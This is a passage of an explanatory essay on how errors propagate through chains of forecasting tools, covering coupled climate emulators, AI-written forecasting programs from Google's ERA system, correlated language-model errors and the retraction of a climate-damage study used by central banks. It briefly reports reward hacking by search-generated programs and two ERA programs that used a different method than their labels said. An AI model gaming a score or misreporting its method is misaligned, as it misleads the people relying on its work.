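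Aggarwal and colleagues also measured the damping by warming the top 100 meters of the ocean by 2 °C and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. The extra warmth at the surface fell from 1.90 to 0.98 °C in four years, equivalent to about 85% of it remaining each year. At that rate, a constant error added every year would level off at six or seven times its yearly size. These figures come from a single five-year test, and the deep ocean may respond much more slowly.

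ACE2-NEMO's early drift had different causes. Nothing in the model pulled total sea level or the water budget back to normal, and ACE2 received ocean conditions unlike those in its training data. A loop is more likely to stay stable if errors fade between steps, if all the heat and water leaving one model enters the other, and if both models have been trained on the kind of input they will receive in the loop. Joint training helps with the last condition because each model is trained on the other's imperfect output.

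It is less clear whether joint training also produces realistic feedback. Antonio and colleagues suggest that it gave ACE2 the wind response that SamudrACE has and ACE2-NEMO lacks. But Duncan and colleagues found that ACE2's response to sea temperatures hardly changed during joint training. The difference could also come from the training data, since SamudrACE's atmosphere was trained on CM4 and ACE2-NEMO's on ERA5. FASST had no joint training, and its El Niño variations were also too weak, at about 60% of the reference model's, but this doesn't settle the question.

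One long, stable run is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems. DLESyM joins a learned atmosphere to a learned ocean that simulates only sea surface temperature (*DLESyM-Ocean*, 2026). Its developers ran it stably for 1,000 years. But when *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) started it from 200 different dates, about 14% of the runs became unstable within 90 years. If failures occurred at a constant rate, about one in five runs would last 1,000 years, so a developer who tried only one run could miss the problem.

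### Correcting drift after training

Retraining a large emulator takes a lot of computing, so some researchers try to correct a finished one. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments under human supervision to find which weights caused an error and change them. In a later version of DLESyM, the default pair of ocean and atmosphere models made Arctic air 5.8 to 7.1 °C too warm. Replacing the ocean model with another from the same release removed most of the excess warmth in a one-year test, while replacing the atmosphere model had little effect.

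The researchers therefore recalculated part of the ocean model's output stage and subtracted most of its average warming tendency. The Arctic bias fell to between 0.5 and 2.0 °C, and the global error in air temperature fell by 35 to 38%. But each edited run failed between 9 and 26 of 80 checks on other aspects of the climate. For example, summer results for European seas became less accurate. All of the test periods fell within the years used to train DLESyM.

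In another emulator, NeuralGCM, the learned part amplified wind disturbances high in the atmosphere until the simulation broke down after about four months. Halving a small set of weights reduced that amplification. This change and a correction to air pressure together kept all six test runs within broad limits for 20 years, though one developed an unrealistically cold polar region. Setting the same weights to zero made the winds too strong.

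Correcting a model's output can work as well as changing its weights, and is simpler. The weather model Pangu-Weather cools by about 0.03 °C a day when each forecast becomes the input to the next. Editing its weights reduced the cooling, but adding a constant amount of warmth after every step worked at least as well in ten-day tests. That constant is essentially a flux adjustment, and it doesn't fix the cause of the cooling.

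*CasEm* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) instead adds a second, smaller model outside the loop. The small model predicts a few large-scale totals, such as the water in the air over each region, and the main emulator adjusts its detailed forecast to match. The small model takes no input from the main emulator, so the main emulator's accumulated errors cannot affect the totals. In ten-year climate simulations, this method reduced the error in average conditions by 67% for one emulator and 46% for another, and added less than 3% to the running time.

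The method works only if the totals account for much of the error and the small model can predict them without the details. A simulated molecule of 22 atoms meets both conditions, because its overall motion does not depend on how its atoms vibrate. With one of the two emulators tested, guidance reduced the error after 10,000 steps from 32.9 to 1.27. A one-step test would not have shown this benefit, because the error after one step was almost the same with guidance (0.199) as without it (0.200).

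### Models that learn from one another's output

Tools can also affect one another through their training data. *Long-Range Distillation* discarded the failed DLESyM runs and trained new forecasting models on about 15,000 years of simulated weather from the others. This chain from DLESyM to the new models would become a loop if a later version of DLESyM learned from their forecasts. Errors would return more slowly in this loop than in the exchange between an atmosphere and an ocean, because they would come back only when someone trained a new generation of models.

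*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) examines this slower loop in models that generate text. Earlier research mostly considered models that learn from their own output. Such models gradually lose the ability to reproduce rare cases and may eventually produce nonsense, but keeping some of the original human data in their training limits the damage.

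In this setup, several developers each have private data and share a public collection. After the first round of training, every model adds newly generated text to a common pool. Each developer then trains the next generation on a mixture of the original data and the pool. The fraction from the pool, *α*, acts much like the fraction of error kept in the repeated-step formula.

Vu and colleagues analyzed a simple version in which each model fits a straight-line relationship. If all of the new training data are generated (*α* = 1), the variance of the random errors grows by the same amount each generation. If some original data remain, the errors settle at a limit under fairly general conditions. When a developer's private data lack some type of case, training on text from another model that was trained on such cases can even remove the resulting bias.

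They then tested real language models. One model started with science questions and the other with school mathematics, and both also trained on a public collection of books. The table shows prediction losses (lower is better) for a pair of Llama models with about a billion weights each, after 15 generations.

| Test | At the start | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
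| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half of the data was generated, each model became much better at the other's subject and only slightly worse at its own. When all of the data was generated, each model still improved at the other's subject, but the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics. Results were similar for larger and smaller models and for groups of three.

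The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. For the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half of the data was generated, but fell slightly to 0.70 when none was. If a developer compared two such models to catch mistakes, their agreement would be less informative after each round, because one model may have learned its answer from the other.

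The experiment probably favors the exchange because the models generated text from prompts taken from their private data, so the pool always contained material on exactly the two subjects being tested. Text collected from the internet would be less focused, but it would also include new human writing, which the experiment left out. The largest models had only three billion weights, and the researchers adapted existing models instead of training new ones. They measured loss and similarity, which don't show how often the two models came to make the same mistake.

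## What changes when AI builds the tools?

People took a long time to design the climate models in these chains and loops. An AI system can write and test thousands of candidate tools in a few days, keep the one with the best score, and start again when new data arrive. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), described in *Nature* in May 2026, is a well-documented example.

### How ERA builds a forecasting tool

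A user gives ERA a description of the task, some data, and a score to improve. ERA then repeats a cycle:

1. A language model writes a Python program that attempts the task.
2. ERA runs the program in an isolated computing environment and calculates its score.
3. ERA adds the program to a tree, as a branch of the program it came from.
4. A selection rule picks one program from anywhere in the tree.
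5. The language model receives that program and its score, and writes a new version, which goes back to step 2.

The rule in step 4 balances improving the best programs against trying neglected ones. It picks the program with the highest value of

rank + (1/*n*) × √*N* / (1 + *v*)

Here *n* is the number of programs in the tree, *v* counts a program and all its descendants, and *N* is the sum of *v* over the whole tree. Suppose rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and a tree holds 100 programs with an *N* of 400. If the best program has 18 descendants, its value is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The second-best program has no descendants, so its value is 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09, and ERA works on that one next. This lets the search leave a line of programs that has stopped improving and return to an older branch.

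Users can also put research ideas into the instructions. For COVID-19 forecasts, Aygün and colleagues had ERA re-create eight human teams' models from their short public descriptions. They then asked a language model to compare the programs in pairs, and told ERA to combine the best parts of each pair. Each search produced 2,000 programs, and each program took about 1.2 minutes to run.

### Forecasting hospital admissions

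The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a public forecasting hub for COVID-19. Every week, dozens of teams forecast new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each forecast has 23 quantiles. The hub combines the submissions into a joint forecast, called an ensemble, which has long been the benchmark for individual forecasts.

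The hub uses the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. The penalty for a 95% interval is 2.5% of its width, plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, if it does. For example, an interval from 80 to 120 admissions gets a penalty of 1 point if there are 100 admissions and 11 points if there are 130. The WIS averages such penalties over 11 intervals and adds a penalty for the error of the median forecast.

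Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the 2024–25 season. For each period, ERA chose a program by its score over six validation weeks and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. In a second experiment, they tested several dozen ERA programs on three weeks in April 2025 that ERA's searches had not used. Fourteen beat the CDC ensemble. Ten of these combined two human methods, three came from ideas that other AI systems proposed, and one re-created a human team's model. Nine other programs did worse than the hub's simple baseline.

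| Forecast | Average WIS, whole season | Average WIS, three weeks in April |
|---|---|---|
| CDC ensemble | 29 | 12.85 |
| ERA, choosing a new program for each period | 26 | 14.39 |
| Best of the 14 ERA programs | not tested | 11.63 |

Both experiments used past data, which gave ERA an advantage. It worked with admissions figures as they stood on May 1, 2025, while the human teams had forecast from the figures available each week. The April test also provides less evidence than 624 independent forecasts would, because many states follow the same national wave. A method that happens to suit those three weeks will do well in many places at once. The ERA method that did best over the whole season was 12% worse than the ensemble in April.

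Live forecasts avoid the problem of revised data. Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that an ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles that season. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) rank Google's forecasts first for all three viruses on average over the season.

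These rankings come from Google and its collaborators. According to Google Research (2026), the professor who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards was a consultant on the project, and in April there was no public leaderboard for RSV. The rankings also cover only one season, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that performance varied by season and that no type of model was consistently best, although ensembles did well overall. Google's entry was an ensemble, which may explain part of its success. Even so, a full live season is much stronger evidence than three weeks of past data.

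ERA's forecasts also appear to feed into the CDC's flu ensemble. A February forecast file from CDC (2026) lists Google's flu model among the state forecasts, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) explains that its state charts show only forecasts included in the ensemble. If ERA's forecasts are included, a hospital that plans its beds from the ensemble already depends partly on code written by AI.

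### The best score is partly luck

ERA keeps the program with the best score, but any score from limited data is partly luck. Suppose 100 programs forecast equally well and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner will look 2.5 points better than it is. With 2,000 programs, the figure is 3.4 points.

Real programs also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score usually brings some real improvement. The table illustrates how much for 100 unrelated candidates.

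| Spread of true quality, in points | Winner's apparent lead over the average program | Its real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

ERA builds new programs from earlier ones and scores them all on the same test weeks, so their scores share much of the same luck. The winner therefore probably gains less from luck than the table shows.

Luck does more harm in a chain if it also affects the stated uncertainty. Suppose each of 100 tools has errors with a true standard deviation of 10 admissions, and each tool estimates this figure from 50 unrelated past forecasts. The estimates will vary by about 10%. If a developer chooses the tool with the smallest estimate, that estimate will be about 7.5, and the tool's 95% intervals will cover only about 86% of outcomes. If a human team chose among three models in the same way, the chosen model's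 intervals would also be too narrow, but they would still cover about 93%.

If developers choose every tool in a chain this way, each tool will tend to understate its spread, and the final interval will also be too narrow.

A fair test requires data that wasn't used to choose the program. The program that did best in the April test had ranked second in the validation weeks, so the validation score was a useful guide. But the best result among several dozen programs is still partly luck, even on new data. If a developer sees the test results and searches again, the test weeks become part of the selection process.

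One comparison of ERA with simple repeated attempts used only validation data. On a flu task, ERA with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a WIS of 72.70, while the best of 1,000 separate attempts by the same model reached 92.39. Both figures are the best of three experiments, and they don't show how much of the gain would remain in new weeks.

A program can also score well and fail at something the score does not measure. Aygün and colleagues had ERA write programs that merge gene-activity data from different laboratories. The searches used samples of 20,000 cells, while the final test used six datasets with 1.7 million cells in total. They ran three searches for each method. For three of the methods, the program from the weakest search completed only 30, 45 and 57 of the 78 test measurements. The searches had not penalized programs for needing too much memory or time on large datasets.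 A tool in a chain could fail in the same way when an upstream tool starts sending it more data.

The choice of score affects what a search finds. Martinson and colleagues report that scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the intended task better. On that scale, a 10% error counts about equally in a large state and a small one. In another project, researchers used ERA to build models that predict the activity of a simulated zebrafish brain. When only a prediction score guided the search, the models relied on statistical shortcuts. When the researchers also supplied the brain's wiring diagram, ERA recovered the actual circuit, and its models worked on new visual patterns too.

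Some AI builders make several such choices in a row. The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, searches in four stages and starts each later stage from the previous stage's best program. A mistake in a high-scoring program can therefore pass into everything built on it. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations and a lack of rigorous method among the system's common failures.

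### Tools with a common author

If the same language model writes several tools, they may share its habits and misunderstandings. Combining the tools' forecasts would then reduce the error less than expected. Suppose *n* tools each have errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of

σ²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second part shrinks toward zero but the first part stays the same. The table gives the resulting standard deviation if each tool alone has a standard deviation of 1.

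| Correlation between errors | 5 tools | 20 tools | Unlimited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 20 tools are as good as three unrelated ones. A program that assumes no correlation would make its 95% intervals 2.6 times too narrow, so they would cover only about 55% of outcomes.

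*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on test questions. In one of several collections of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, with the same basic design or of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even after allowing for those factors, so buying the best model from each of several companies may bring less variety than a developer expects.

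The figure was higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

The paper attributes the vote's weak result to shared errors. Comparing the vote with the best model is not quite fair, because the vote also includes weaker models, but simple arithmetic supports the paper's explanation. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

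*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little variety among them. Models that were more alike tended to fail together, but the link was modest, partly because the models varied so little. The paper suggests that companies have converged on similar training data and designs, and that some may have trained their models on the output of others.

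None of these experiments shows that forecasting tools written by language models make correlated errors. They measured answers to multiple-choice questions, and an agreement rate of 60% among wrong answers does not mean that *ρ* is 0.6. A tool's errors also depend on its data and method, and a language model that gets a law wrong may still write a good regression.

However, some evidence suggests that AI-written tools resemble one another. Aygün and colleagues compared the code of ERA's gene-data programs using the kind of similarity score that Vu and colleagues used for answers, which has a maximum of 1. Every pair scored above 0.85, while programs for an unrelated task scored 0.74 on average. When ERA wrote separate programs for 92 forecasting datasets, it strongly favored a few families of methods. Among the 14 successful COVID-19 programs, the most common components were two simple human-built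 models, one based on historical averages and the other on recent trends.

Code similarity alone doesn't show whether tools will make similar errors, since even very different programs can fail together if they all rely on the same data. Martinson and colleagues describe the models that ERA found for the live season as methodologically diverse. To settle the question, someone would have to run many AI-written tools on the same weeks, measure how strongly their errors correlate, and do the same for human-written tools. The comparison is needed because human forecasters also tend to miss the same sudden wave. Outside researchers could start with the best programs for each task, which Google has published.

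ERA borrows from human methods, which complicates such a comparison. If a program combines two human teams' models, its errors may be correlated with theirs. An ensemble of all three would then have less variety than an ensemble of three independent models.

### Replacing tools faster than anyone can check them

A 2,000-program search for a COVID-19 tool takes about 40 hours of computing, or less than a day if several programs run at once. Checking the winning program on live data takes much longer, because hospitals report once a week and the longest forecast is for several weeks ahead.

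In the test on the 2024–25 season, ERA started a new search every two weeks. At that pace, each tool would make two or three weekly forecasts before the next tool replaced it, and some of the outcomes would become known only afterward. Fifty weekly outcomes would take almost a year to collect and cover about 25 tools.

A chain changes more often than any one of its tools. If a supplier replaced its temperature, demand and price tools every two weeks on different days, the chain would change 78 times a year, or about every five days. Fifty daily outcomes would then come from about ten versions of the chain. Changing one tool can also make the tools that use its output less accurate. If the old temperature tool ran two degrees too warm and the demand tool had learned to correct for that, replacing the temperature tool with a more accurate one would make the demand forecasts worse.

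The same speed makes rerunning old cases practical. Before switching to a new tool, the supplier could feed it the past year's inputs, pass its output through the rest of the chain, and compare the final prices with what happened. With tools as fast as ERA's COVID-19 programs, this might take hours. The supplier would need to have saved each day's inputs as they stood that day, before later corrections, and to have excluded some of those days from every search. A composite that passed could still fail after a sudden change in the market.

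Replacing tools slowly also has drawbacks. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams tended to forecast better the more years they had taken part, with a clear statistical link in four seasons. Google's machine-written ensemble did well in its first season, so an AI builder may not need as many years of practice, although this one had the human teams' published methods to learn from.

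### How far the climate comparison holds

Predictive tools built by people can share ancestry too. Climate centers in Britain, France and Italy have used the same ocean model, NEMO, and Australia's ACCESS model has used the British atmosphere model. Modeling groups also read one another's papers and adjust their models to the same observations. Counting climate models therefore overstates how many independent predictions there are, as it would with AI-built tools. But climate groups usually publish which components they use, so others can trace what the models share, while a company that buys a forecasting tool may not know which language model wrote it.

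Physical climate models also have to conserve energy and mass. If heat leaves the simulated atmosphere and does not reach the ocean, a modeler can find the fault without waiting to see whether a forecast was right. Clouds and other small-scale processes still require approximations, but conservation limits how wrong a model can be without anyone noticing.

A tool that forecasts prices or hospital admissions has few such checks. It can reject a forecast of negative admissions, or of more patients than there are people, but those limits catch only gross errors. Martinson and colleagues used a partial substitute, an automated judge that checks whether a program follows the scientific theory it is supposed to use. The judge can confirm that a program contains the right equations, but not that the theory fits the current outbreak.

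The last links of the climate chain lack conservation laws too. No physical law determines how much economic damage a degree of warming causes, and in the six-model study, uncertainty grew again at that step. Climate economics is therefore a closer precedent than climate physics for forecasts of electricity prices or hospital beds.

Climate science has another strength, which is that it compares models publicly. The CMIP5 simulations, for example, came from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which has organized shared experiments since the 1990s. The CDC's hubs compare disease forecasts in a similar way, with the advantage over CMIP that the actual outcomes are known within weeks. AI-built tools can enter such comparisons, as Google's did. But someone has to organize and pay for the comparisons, and a tool that a company uses only internally may never be included. The hubs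 also compare finished forecasts, so they would not show whether a tool works well as one step in someone else's chain of tools.

AI-built tools also have advantages. A developer with fast tools can often run every combination of them, which no climate project can do with its models. If a chain has three links and each link has five alternative tools, there are 125 possible chains. At 1.2 minutes per tool, running them all would take about seven and a half hours on one machine. The results would show how much the final forecast depends on the choice of tools, but they would not reveal errors that all 15 tools share.

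An AI builder can also write tests and record its assumptions with little effort, whereas human modelers often leave both for later. The records still need checking. Experts working with Aygün and colleagues read 33 of ERA's gene-data programs and found that 31 followed their instructions and two used other methods. One of the two was supposed to implement LIGER but used ComBat, which ERA had also chosen for a program when given no method. A developer who relied on the names would have counted the two ComBat programs as independent methods. A test written by the same language model might also have missed the substitution if it checked only that the program ran and gave plausible results.

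## What happens when a link proves wrong after others have relied on it?

Experts caught ERA's two mislabeled programs by reading the code, but other faults go unnoticed until people have built on the result. In climate economics, a chain built by people carried one study's damage estimates into the risk calculations of central banks, and the authors retracted the study nearly 20 months after publication. The people involved published most of the steps, so outsiders can trace the fault from the original data to a bank's bond portfolio and see how far the correction spread.

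### From regional data to bond prices

The chain began with economic output figures for more than 1,600 regions worldwide. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) used regression to estimate how temperature and rainfall had affected growth in those regions, then projected the effects forward. They concluded that, whatever happened to emissions, world income within 26 years would be 19% lower than it would be without climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29%. *Nature* published the paper in April 2024.

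The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test how they would cope with climate change and climate policy. It released its fifth set, Phase V, in November 2024. NGFS (2024) listed a new damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output, as one of two main updates. The formula came from Kotz and colleagues.

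*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scenarios' models connect. Three integrated assessment models calculate emissions under each climate policy, and a simple climate model, MAGICC, converts the emissions into global temperatures. A damage function converts the temperatures into lost output, and a macroeconomic model, NiGEM, estimates the wider effects on each economy. In one version, the damages also feed back into an integrated assessment model and change its results.

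Other organizations then built on Phase V. Ortec Finance, which sells risk software to financial institutions, added it to a product and noted that the new damage function raised the physical damage projected by mid-century two- to four-fold. The Bank of England (2026) has used Phase V since 2025 to estimate possible losses on its own bonds. In its calculation, a country that loses output becomes a riskier borrower, so investors demand a higher return and the price of its bonds falls. An error in decades-old regional accounts could therefore change the estimated value of British government bonds.

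### One country in the data

In August 2025, *Nature* published a critique by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang. They had repeated the analysis many times, leaving out a different country each time. According to the Daily Herald, every country but one made only a slight difference. The exception was Uzbekistan, and The Times of Central Asia gives the effect of removing it:

| Data used | Loss of world output by 2050 | By 2100 |
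|---|---|---|
| All countries | 19% | 62% |
| All except Uzbekistan | 6% | 23% |

The critics had noticed that a 62% loss was roughly three times larger than similar earlier estimates. In the dataset, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000. The authors' employer, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), traced the errors to the figures for 1995–1999. If those were too high, a correct figure for 2000 would look like a collapse in output.

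One small country can have this much influence because the regression minimizes squared misses. Suppose growth in a typical region misses the fitted line by 5 percentage points, and a false collapse misses it by 90. The false collapse's miss is 18 times as large, so it counts as much as 18² = 324 typical misses. If the weather was also unusual that year, the regression will attribute much of the collapse to the weather and apply the same relationship to every other region.

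### Regions that rise and fall together

A week later, *Nature* published a second critique, about the width of the intervals. Kotz and colleagues had divided each country into about 20 regions on average, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations as a study of whole countries. But regions of one country share a government, a currency and a business cycle, so 20 regions contain much less information than 20 separate countries.

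Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, measured this using the residuals, the parts of each region's growth that the regression left unexplained.

| Pairs compared | Average correlation of residuals |
|---|---|
| Consecutive years, same region | 0.03 |
| Regions of one country, under 1,000 km apart | 0.65 |
| Regions of one country, over 1,000 km apart | 0.66 |
| Regions of different countries, under 1,000 km apart | 0.17 |
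| Regions of different countries, over 1,000 km apart | −0.02 |
| Regions of different European Union countries | 0.30 |

The original analysis allowed for correlation between years within a region, where Schötz found almost none, but assumed none between regions. Ignoring this dependence made the intervals too narrow, as it does in a chain of tools. By the same arithmetic as for tools with a common author, the average of 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 is only as reliable as the average of 1.5 unrelated regions, and an interval that assumes no correlation should be 3.7 times as wide. The exact effect on a regression also depends on how the weather varies between regions.

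Schötz then recalculated the intervals with methods Kotz and colleagues had already used, but grouped the data to allow for correlation within countries. The high- and low-emissions futures, which became statistically distinguishable in 2049 in the original results, now remained indistinguishable until at least 2100. Annual average temperature, the most important variable in the original study, no longer had a statistically significant effect.

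A non-significant result means that the damage estimated from these data could be due to chance, but warming may still do damage. The climate variables had never explained much of the variation in growth. Adding all of them to the regression raised the explained share only from 25.5% to 29.1%.

### The revision and the retraction

The authors posted a revised analysis on August 6, 2025, the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls to limit the influence of odd values, and allowed for some correlation between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the mid-century loss at 17%, down from 19%. The estimated yearly damage fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, which is about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C instead of six. The authors told Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn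 research, that the uncertainty range had grown.

The 17% loss is hard to reconcile with the 6% that Bearpark and colleagues found. They left out one country, while the original authors corrected that country's data and changed their method at the same time. The small move from 19% to 17% does not show that the data error was harmless, because the other changes may have offset the effect of correcting it. Results after each separate change would show how much each one mattered.

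*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute took full responsibility for the oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review.

Schötz, who also works at PIK, told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection. It allowed for correlation between nearby regions but not between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations faded with distance. Schötz's figures may explain the disagreement. Most distant pairs of regions lie in different countries and have almost no correlation, so the average falls with distance. Within a country, the correlation does not fall with distance at all, and it is especially high in large countries such as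 China (0.79) and the United States (0.76). A correction based on distance alone would miss many correlated pairs that are far apart but in the same country. This evidence favors Schötz, although it comes from the original regression and the revised one may leave different residuals.

In *Climate economics isn't broken*, researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, report that their own projections, which use different data, agree with those of Kotz and colleagues in sign and order of magnitude. This supports the Kotz paper's general message that losses would be substantial, but two estimates could agree in this way and still differ threefold, as 6% and 19% do. The institute also describes a third critique, by an author named Hopper, who argued that adding up effects over many years without letting them fade had probably exaggerated the damage.

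### How the correction reached users

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | *Nature* publishes the paper |
| November 2024 | NGFS releases Phase V |
| August 2025 | *Nature* publishes both critiques; the authors post a revision; NGFS puts a notice on its website |
| November 2025 | NGFS lists the affected outputs |
| December 3, 2025 | The authors retract the paper; NGFS issues a statement the same day |
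| June 2026 | The Bank of England publishes recalculated bond losses |
| End of 2026 | Date NGFS gave for replacement scenarios |

NGFS reacted quickly, but its first notice was too reassuring. In August 2025, NGFS told users on the Phase V download page (NGFS, 2024) that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results." That was the authors' assessment, and nobody had yet peer-reviewed the revision. By the critics' test, the estimated mid-century loss had fallen by two-thirds. In April 2026, four months after the retraction, the page still carried the August notice and did not mention the retraction.

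The list that Ju and colleagues published in November was more useful because it showed which numbers to distrust. It covered all results from the version with the loop, all of NiGEM's results that included physical damage, and every output figure with "Kotz-Wenz" in its name. The rest of Phase V, earlier phases and a separate set of short-term scenarios did not use the paper. NGFS (2025) said in December that estimates of damage from individual extreme events were also sound, since they came from Phase IV. A bank that had used only the effects of climate policy, such as carbon prices, could therefore keep its results.

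In the December statement, NGFS promised an updated method in its next scenarios and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. It also repeated that neither it nor its members accept liability for any use of the scenarios, which leaves users to manage their own risks. The promised date followed the normal two-year cycle described in PIK's *NGFS VI*, under which an update was due in 2026 anyway. As of October 23, 2026, 14 months after the first notice, Phase VI was not among the latest items on the NGFS publications list.

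### What users changed

The clearest evidence of a response comes from the Bank of England, which kept Phase V but replaced the damage function with a range of alternatives from other research. It then recalculated its bond losses under the scenario in which governments keep their current policies. Most of the alternatives gave smaller losses than Phase V, but the most pessimistic gave similar ones.

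The fault affected some of the Bank's results much more than others. Under current policies, Phase V implied a 3.3% loss on the £382 billion of government bonds that the Bank held for monetary policy, all of it from physical damage. The largest loss, nearly 9%, came in a scenario where the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050. Most of that loss came from higher interest rates as carbon prices pushed up inflation, so it depended little on the retracted paper.

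The Bank has also used scenario analysis in its internal credit ratings, for foreign governments since 2025 and for financial firms since 2026. These ratings help determine how much the Bank will lend to or invest in each borrower, and how much capital it sets aside. Its published recalculation covers bond losses. If a rating drew on the faulty damage estimates, the Bank would also have to recalculate that rating and reconsider any lending or investment limit based on it.

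The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which assesses Britain's public finances, had also relied on the paper just before the critiques appeared. OBR's *Risks around the estimates of climate damage costs*, a box from its July 2025 report, cites Kotz and colleagues when describing its damage function. That report estimated that 3 °C of warming could cost Britain 8% of its output by the early 2070s, up from 5% in the previous year's estimate, according to Carbon Brief's *OBR*. In August 2026, the online box still had no note about the retraction. The next annual report, OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), concentrates on long-term spending, taxes and debt and has no chapter on climate damage, so readers had no obvious replacement for the figure.

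Several large users avoided the retracted estimates because they were slow to adopt new releases or had finished their work earlier. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists stress tests, in which supervisors check whether banks could survive a crisis. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used Phase II for their tests, Singapore used Phase III, and Hong Kong and Japan used Phase IV, none of which contains the retracted estimates.

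Nobody has published a full list of Phase V users. Global Credit Data (2026) names ten institutions whose work appears in the latest NGFS user guide, including the International Monetary Fund, McKinsey and Bloomberg. That list covers NGFS scenarios in general, so it does not show which institutions used the faulty numbers.

### Routine updates change the numbers too

Users of a chain have to deal with revised inputs even when nobody has made a mistake. In *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026) compared 254 variables across four NGFS releases, from Phase II to Phase V, using the three integrated assessment models and five scenarios. They varied the release, model and scenario one at a time to isolate the effect of each.

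The difference between releases can be split into two parts. One comes from new starting values, such as a revised figure for steel production in 2020. The other, called recalibration, comes from changes to the model's settings and assumptions. For example, suppose an old release starts at 100 and grows by 10% to 110, while a new one starts at 120 and grows by 5% to 126. The new starting value alone would raise the result by 22, from 110 to 132, and recalibration then lowers it by 6, to 126. The total change is only 16 because the two effects partly offset each other.

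The table shows how often each part was larger than the difference between scenarios.

| Part of the revision | Over five years (2020–2025) | Over 30 years (2020–2050) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | 85% of variables | nearly half |
| New starting values | nearly 80% | 23% |

Later releases do not necessarily converge on one estimate, as the steel figures show. The figure for world production in 2020 rose from about 1.7 billion tons in Phase II to nearly 2 billion in Phase IV, then fell slightly in Phase V. Yet Phase V's figure for 2050 is more than 20% higher than Phase IV's.

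These percentages do not measure how accurate the scenarios are. A scenario describes what would happen if governments followed a certain policy, so it can be useful even if they never do. The 85% figure also partly reflects how little the scenarios differ at first. For example, in the scenario with delayed climate action, governments keep their existing policies until 2030, so in 2025 it should still match the scenario in which those policies never change. The study includes only variables that NGFS defined consistently in all four releases, which would exclude the "Kotz-Wenz" figures, so it mostly measures ordinary updating rather than the effect of the retraction.

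The release number therefore matters as much to a downstream user as the scenario's name. A bank that compares net zero figures from one release with current-policy figures from another could mistake a routine revision for an effect of climate policy.

### What a chain needs for a recall

Finding the fault required public data and code. Schötz worked from files that Kotz and colleagues had posted. Leaving out one country at a time needs only one extra run per country, so an AI builder could run the test automatically before releasing a tool. If a company had sold the damage function without its data, outsiders could have noticed that the result was unusually high, but they couldn't have traced it to Uzbekistan's data.

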